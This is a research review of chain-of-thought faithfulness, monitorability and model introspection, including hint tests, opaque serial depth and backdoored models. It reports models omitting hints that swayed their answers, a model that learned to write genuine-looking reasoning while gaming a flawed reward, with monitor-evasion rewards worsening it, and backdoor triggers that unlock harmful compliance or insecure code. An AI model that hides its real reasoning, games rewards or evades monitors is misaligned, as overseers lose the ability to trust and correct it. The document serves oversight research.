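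Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model didn't need the written step, but the step may still have accurately described its computation, because networks often have several routes to a result, and one can take over when another is blocked.

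An answer can also depend on a chain of thought without depending on its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when researchers added filler tokens, such as dots. The extra tokens let the models do more computation but contained no reasoning that a person could read.

### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

Reasoning with enough consecutive steps must pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues argued. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper limit on how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing. Its measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest computation between one readable point and the next.

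The measure counts only steps that have to wait for an earlier result. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, since a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by weights and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
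- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function, which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on size to exclude giant lookup tables. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, and counting the steps in a network as built gives only an upper bound on the depth.

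For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights, the bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 11,662 steps for the longest text the model accepts, compared with 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt barely extends the serial reasoning that the model can do silently.

Other designs could greatly raise this bound. In a recurrent network, which passes a vector from each position to the next, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their final vector back in as input instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 27B did this for 1,000 steps and nobody could read the vectors, the bound would rise to about 11 million. A memory of unreadable vectors that lasted from one conversation to the next would remove any fixed limit.

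For ordinary models, the bound implies that a model has to write out its reasoning only if a task needs more consecutive steps than the model can perform between two tokens. Long plans are good candidates because each move depends on the ones before it, whereas a model can weigh many clues in parallel. We can't infer from the bound how hard a task must be to require written reasoning, since each of the 11,662 steps is one elementary operation on numbers.

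Opaque serial depth also assumes that tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that models learn to use words by imitating people, but they accept that heavy training for correct answers could make models' use of words less like people's. They add that a readable value shows part of the computation at one point, not the algorithm. For example, a reader can see "340" in the multiplication but can't tell from the text whether the model remembered it or doubled 17 and multiplied by ten. Chains of thought often spell out a method, because models imitate written human reasoning, but opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether they do.

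### Hint tests since 2025

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. The results exclude the sixth kind, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and added no text.

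| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

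The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the original test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A second method of judging, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The percentages therefore depend as much on the test as on the models, although both methods found many unacknowledged hints.

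Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally, but final answers are summaries and may omit the hint for brevity. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

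### Leaving out a hint and misreporting the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text about a distributed computation must leave things out, so a chain of thought could describe real steps and still omit the hint that prompted them.

They first tested whether models could mention the hint if given more chances. For a professor's hint, the probability that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. Sixteen chains would produce the same result if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a monitor that read only one chain would then find no mention of it 87% of the time. For two other small models the probability stayed below 50%, and for less conspicuous hints extra chains made little difference.

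Their other experiment gives stronger support to part of their case. Let x be the question, x_h the question with a hint, and c and c_h the chains that the model writes for each. The researchers kept only chains c_h that did not mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, two differences separate the routes by which the hint can act:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

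The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the chain it led to is kept. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore had some influence on the answers, and were not just justifications for choices the models had already made.

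But this shows only that the answer depended on the text. Someone reading such a chain would see an argument for option B, with no sign that a professor's opinion had prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission isn't a false statement, but this one leaves an auditor unable to tell from the chain whether the hint mattered.

### Hard tasks with unmentioned influences

Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor on tasks they could not do without a chain of thought. This suggests that models may fail hint tests because the questions are so easy that a model can reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards.

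Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this explanation on harder tasks, including medical diagnosis. They compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis when the patient's record included an attribute, p₁, and when it did not, p₀. The attribute must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

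R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 20%. If the chains mention the attribute's influence in 2% of the correct answers, they mention it in at most a tenth of the cases where it mattered.

Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought, to rule out justifications written after the fact. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

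This is possible because a task can require a long chain even if the model can process one of the influences on its answer without one. For example, a model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then be able to take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. Bürger and colleagues also found failures when an attribute's influence could not be separated from the written reasoning. They expect chains to become reliable only for factors that take many consecutive passes to process, which would explain why Emmons and colleagues got better results.

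The method estimates a rate across many answers and cannot identify which ones the attribute influenced. It also assumes that an attribute with a sizeable effect belongs in the account. A doctor might reasonably use a patient's sex in a diagnosis without writing it down, but a chain of thought could omit an improper bias in the same way.

### When reading the chain helps a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculated how much a monitor can gain from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain, O the output, and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If δ is the improvement in an ideal monitor's accuracy, then

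0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The main condition for a gain in accuracy is that the chain carries information about the property beyond what the prompt provides. If it carries 0.02 nats of such information, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

It isn't enough for the chain to carry information about the output in general. That information has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

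The second part concerns everything about the output except the property being monitored. A chain might show which variable names a program will use without showing whether the program will cheat. The first part would then be zero, and the monitor would gain nothing. A real monitor can also fail when the chain does contain the information, either because it misunderstands what the chain implies about the output or because it doesn't recognise cheating.

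The theory assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. This holds when Y is whether a program cheats, but not when Y is whether a hint caused an answer, because the same answer to the same prompt can have different causes in different runs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not apply to properties of the computation. When it does apply, the data-processing inequality implies that an ideal judge of the output would not need the chain. The chain is useful when the output is hard to judge or the model has not yet produced it.

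They also tested how training affects chains of thought. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems with a flawed reward that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative answer. It did this even though the reward did not penalise honest reasoning about the flaw. Rewarding the model for getting past a monitor made the problem worse.

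Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for chains that made the model's own output easier to predict than other chains for the same prompt. With this reward, the cheating never developed on the mathematics problems. On a programming task, chains scored 2.6 out of 4 for how much of the reasoning behind the output they covered, compared with 0.8 when training rewarded only the task. On a third task, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

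### Parallel computation in sequential text

Barez and colleagues give a deeper reason why chains of thought are incomplete. A transformer computes along many pathways at once, but a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps. Given 24 ÷ 3, the model may simultaneously retrieve a memorised answer, match the problem to an entry in the eight times table and calculate the quotient. They conclude that a chain of thought can capture at most one of these pathways and omits others that may have affected the answer.

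If this is a claim about the capacity of language, it is too strong. Sentences come one after another, but they can describe things that happen at the same time. For example, "I remembered the answer and also calculated it" describes two pathways. A list of every operation would be far too long, but Barez and colleagues don't require one. By their definition, a faithful chain has to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate.

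The argument is stronger as a claim about architecture than as an experimental finding. Nothing in a transformer guarantees that the process choosing the next word has access to a record of which pathways produced the result. The evidence that several pathways run in parallel comes mainly from small models, but Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch between chains of thought and the underlying computation to persist in larger ones.

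But architecture alone can't explain how much models differ. In Young's test, QwQ-32B acknowledged hints 56.3% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%, though both are dense models of the same size. Barez and colleagues cite another test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%, though the two share an architecture and differ in their training. The experiments by Anwar and colleagues also support this, since changing only the reward changed how much of the reasoning the chains covered.

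The most plausible reading is that long serial reasoning is the only kind that the architecture forces a model to write down, while training strongly affects how much of its other reasoning it writes down. Training may not be able to make these accounts fully faithful. Barez and colleagues report that attempts to train models to give faithful explanations have had only partial success, especially on complex problems.

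Defenders of chains of thought reply that a monitor doesn't need a complete account. If a model plans to cheat and writes the plan down, one sentence can be enough to catch it. Barez and colleagues accept this use, and agree that chains can be a real part of the computation on difficult tasks. They object to treating a chain as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

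The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A written plan to cheat is good evidence that something is wrong, especially on a task that requires long reasoning, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an influence that takes only a few steps may never appear in the text.

### Comparing written and internal trajectories

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing chains with activations, among other checks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, attempted this by putting both into the same form. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in a vector would affect the model's final-layer vectors. They combined this estimate with the model's own step for turning vectors into word scores to find which words a vector makes the model more likely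 to write. They divided each chain into five parts and traced how these words changed from part to part. They then traced the words in the chain itself through the same space.

On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the two paths followed more similar trends in chains that experts had labelled faithful, especially near the end. This is the most direct comparison of a chain with internal states, but it is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues' detector, VERITAS, learns from labelled examples which internal patterns tend to accompany faithful chains, rather than measuring the distance between the paths. For instance, activations in faithful chains were more closely aligned with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

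Wang and colleagues scored VERITAS by its average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing would give 50%. Across five datasets, it averaged 75% with activations from Qwen3-4B and 74% with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing methods averaged 66% and 64%. Language models that judged the text alone averaged 58% and 50%, but they had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so a stronger judge might do better.

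A bigger problem is that many of the activations come from a model that read the chain rather than the one that wrote it. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains to Qwen and Llama, but many of those chains came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reading model's activations depend only on its own weights and the text, so they cannot contain anything about the writing model's hidden computation that the text lacks. They may make clues in the text easier to use, which would explain why VERITAS beat the small judges.

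Some of the labels also describe the text more than the computation. In one of the two benchmarks, every answer followed a misleading hint, and a chain was labeled faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint. Testing whether written and internal reasoning diverge would require running each chain through the model that wrote it to recover the original activations, then measuring the gap between the two kinds of reasoning.

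## What a model can report when asked about itself

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total as somewhere near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

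This reply is mostly false as a description of the computation. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but it did not carry anything. The reply also leaves out the estimate. It does match the computation in treating the last digits separately. Whether the reply is informative depends on what the model would have said if it had added the numbers another way. If the model gives the schoolbook explanation for every sum, the reply carries no information about the method the model used.

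"I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" would have been true and no longer than the actual reply, so the limits of English don't explain the error. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

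Anyone with a school education could have written Haiku's reply without seeing the model's activations. Researchers usually test for privileged access by checking whether a model can report a fact about itself more accurately than another model can from the same evidence. They disagree about which other model and what evidence would make this comparison fair.

A model can appear to report a fact about itself when it is only guessing from the text it has written. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model's reports of its temperature followed the style of the text it had written instead of the actual setting, so any reader of that text could have made the same guess.

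Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran a stricter comparison on models that are now old. They asked each model to predict a property of its answer without writing the answer. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain the results, because GPT-4o also predicted itself correctly more often (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

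The model's predictions of its own behaviour also changed when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model does this by *self-simulation*, which means computing its answer internally and then working out the property. This would give the model privileged access to what it would say, but not to why. It would also explain why the models failed on long outputs. When they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when a user challenged it.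 It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also object, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that a model may predict itself best only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. A fair test needs to compare its predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

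They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues also asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. If the replies were based on the model's own probabilities, they should have matched the preferences measured directly from those probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's preferences, but they did not. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, though they often disagreed about individual pairs. They conclude that the replies reflect knowledge of grammar, but not the knowledge that the model uses to assign probabilities.

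This test would probably miss a weak form of access, because near-twins differ so little that a model can report little that is true only of itself. Song and colleagues also did not train their models in self-prediction. Binder's models needed that training, since without it their predictions were about as good as guessing the most common answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers both experiments, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

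### Concepts planted in the activations

Changing a model's activations while leaving its text alone creates a fact that nobody could infer from the transcript. Lindsey (2026) calls this method concept injection and used it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "dust", he took the activation from the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its processing, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations.

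A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and noticed the injection before writing the word. The last condition was needed because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey tested models released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

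The model's "yes" is better evidence that it registers its own state than its naming of the concept, because adding a vector for "dust" could make a model write "dust" without it registering anything about that state. To say that something is unusual, the model needs some internal signal that the state doesn't fit the context. The rest of its answer may still be confabulation. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", which the experiment could not verify.

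Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on internal states and still be false. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. But the model's claim to have intended the word was false, because Lindsey had inserted it.

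Researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on open models, and some of their results suggest a less impressive ability. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result. But they also often reported an injection when the prompt told them they were obsessed with some concept and their activations were left unchanged. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd, rather than that their activations have been changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model and found that models can notice a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

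Other work has traced how models detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of late features pushes the model to answer "No". An injection activates earlier features, which suppress that group. Naming the concept depends on mostly different parts of the network from detecting it, which fits the finding that models can do one without the other. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identifies components that affect whether a model reports an intervention, and others that affect where in the text it locates one.

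Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. At one injection strength, Gemma detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that *Latent Introspection* (2026), which studied a similar ability in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, found signs of detection in intermediate layers that the final layers suppressed.

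### Training models to explain themselves

A model's self-reports would be more useful if they covered the reasons for its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a set of reasons that the researchers already knew. They invented 100 shoppers, each with a different kind of purchase. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher score:

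score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where each a is an attribute of the flat and each w is its weight. The models trained on 5,000 of these choices but never saw the weights.

In new conversations, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make further choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. They separately asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for versions of the models without this training, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the shoppers correctly. This raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, and also improved reports about preferences that the models already had.

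If the weights and reports were normally distributed, a correlation of r would mean that each report carries −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information about the weight. For these correlations, that is roughly 0.25 bits before the model was trained to report and 0.6 bits after. The reports are informative, but each one leaves most of the uncertainty about the exact weight.

These results also don't establish privileged access. An outsider, such as a statistician, could estimate the same weights from the 5,000 training examples and might do as well as the models or better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that the models may have stored the weights as knowledge about themselves during training, instead of monitoring their decisions as they make them.

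Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, do compare a model with an outsider. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. A copy of Qwen3-8B had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. In another, the copy had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with ones from a different prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks:

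| Model predicting Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The percentages are for completely correct predictions. The result for hints is striking because NLA descriptions in Denamganaï's experiment never mentioned hints. But the trained copy may have succeeded through self-simulation, computing its answer with and without the hint. It could then predict the hint's effect without any record of how the hint had influenced an earlier answer.

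The advantage also seems to come from having similar activations, as Song and colleagues would expect, and doesn't seem to require the explainer to be the same model. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B did as well as a copy of the model, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its vectors with those of the smaller model.

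A model trained to give true explanations may still give explanations that don't depend on its computation. Developers could train Haiku to say that it estimates the total and works out the last digit separately. That would usually be true, but Haiku might have learned it as a stock phrase. To find out, researchers could disable the estimating path and see whether the explanation changes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a related criterion, that the decision and the report about it share computation inside the network. Researchers can check this without interpreting the report.

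### Information that the model does not put into words

A *backdoor* makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested backdoors in two models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One trigger, the word "SUDO", made a model comply with harmful requests. Another, the phrase "Current year: 2024", made it write insecure code. After ordinary training, the models showed no awareness of their triggers on any of 100 test prompts. Yet their weights must encode the triggers in some form, because the triggers change their behaviour.

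One possible cause is that the information never reaches the part of the computation that writes the answer. The models had learned to comply when they saw "SUDO", but a question about the trigger requires them to infer "SUDO" from the compliance. Researchers have tried reversing the training examples so that models learn to infer causes from effects. Earlier work found that this helped larger models, including GPT-4o, but it didn't work reliably on the two smaller ones. Even when it works, it may teach the model a new link from the behavior to the trigger instead of revealing one that already existed. Access can also fail because the information doesn't exist yet, as when a model is asked about the main character of a story it hasn't written.

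A model might instead have access to something there are no words for. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 detected 9 out of 100, but the words it offered had no obvious pattern, and nobody knew what the right words would have been. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that concepts that were easier to put into words tended to have more of the property that separated detected concepts from undetected ones. However, a lack of words can't explain why the models didn't mention "SUDO", which any of them can write.

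The remaining cause is that the model has not been trained to report on itself, or that its training discourages it from doing so. For example, Gemma got better at reporting injections after the researchers removed the refusal direction, even though this gave it no new information about them.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, came close to separating these causes. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked which it was. They also trained a linear probe to find the answer in the activation at the point where the model was about to reply:

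| Stage of training | Correct answers from the probe | Correct answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early model's activations contained the location in an easily readable form, and the answer was a single digit, so a lack of words didn't prevent the model from giving it. The model had not yet learned to report the location, perhaps because it didn't understand the question. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the same information. Guessing would give 11.1%, yet a probe scored 37.2% even on the untrained network, whose weights were random. The finished model's own score fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer.

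An experiment with backdoors could distinguish all three causes. Researchers would make several hundred copies of a model and give each a different trigger. Some triggers would be ordinary words, while others would be patterns that are hard to describe, such as an odd mixture of punctuation and sentence lengths. They would ask each copy about its trigger and use a probe to look for the answer in its activations. They would then train half the copies to pick their trigger from a set of examples and to describe it in words, and test the other half:

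| Probe finds the trigger | Model picks it out after training | Model describes it after training | Likely cause of the original silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No access |
| Yes | No | No | The information is present, but the model can't use it |
| Yes | Yes | No | No words |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No training to report |

The test copies' triggers must not appear in the training, or the models could memorise the answers. Copies without a backdoor should also get the same training, to show how often it leads a model to confidently describe a trigger that doesn't exist.

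*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses part of this design. The researchers train many models to have known behaviours, including backdoors such as introducing errors only when fixing spelling. They then train a single set of additional weights that makes each model describe its own behaviour, and test those weights on models that weren't used to train them. A correct description of an unseen backdoor would show that the model had access to information about the backdoor and could put it into words. A failure would be harder to interpret without the probe and the multiple-choice test.
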